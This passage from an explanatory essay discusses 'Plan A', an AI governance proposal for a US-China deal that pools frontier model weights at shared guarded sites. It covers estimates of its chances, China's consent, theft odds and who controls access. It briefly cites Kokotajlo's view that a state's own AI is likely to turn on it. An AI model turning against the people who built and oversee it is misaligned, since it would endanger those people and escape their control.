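The team doesn't expect the plan to happen. 80,000 Hours reports the team's estimate as 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports individual estimates of 3–15%, and a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan goes ahead. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with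 everyone, but considers the alternatives worse.

One doubtful assumption is that China would consent. The critic noted that China leads in many areas, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity, and may not believe that being some months behind in AI will ruin it. One commentator Mowshowitz quotes thinks China would accept equality but not a deal that preserved American superiority. Open research would suit China in this respect, and the United States might refuse it for the same reason.

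Kokotajlo answers the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation by arguing that the leader has a selfish reason for restraint, because a state's own AI is much more likely to turn on it than its own bombs are to explode by accident (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He expects the deal to resemble the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union more than a signed treaty, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. The Americans worked closely with the Soviets but did not fully trust them, and tried to stop them from spying on the atomic bomb project. In the same interview, he departs from the published plan by suggesting that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both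 supporters and sceptics more willing to slow down. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise.

### Owning a model without holding it

Plan A removes much of the conflict over who may train. A latecomer doesn't need a licence from the leaders or years of secret research, and its company can own and sell a model as good as the leaders' models. But nobody, including the latecomer, may take the weights home. Owning a model normally includes the right to do that, and most of the danger from the spread of frontier AI comes from that right.

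Storing many companies' weights at a few shared sites could make theft much less likely. Suppose forty companies reach the ceiling and each storage site has a 1% chance a year of having its weights stolen. If every company has its own site, the chance of at least one theft is about 33% a year. If they share five guarded sites, it is about 5%, although a single theft could then expose several companies' models.

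The conflict over exclusion would move to these sites. The plan gives the United States and China most of the power to approve models, set the ceiling and decide who gets computing time. A Brazilian company could own a frontier model and lose the use of it because of a dispute between two other governments. Brazil would still be better off than under a treaty that barred it from training, because it would have the published research and engineers who understood it.

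Armed forces would probably resist this most, because a government that relied on AI for its defence would want a copy that no foreign inspector could switch off. If only the United States and China kept such copies, the deal would again have two classes of member, but letting every state have one would spread the weights after all.
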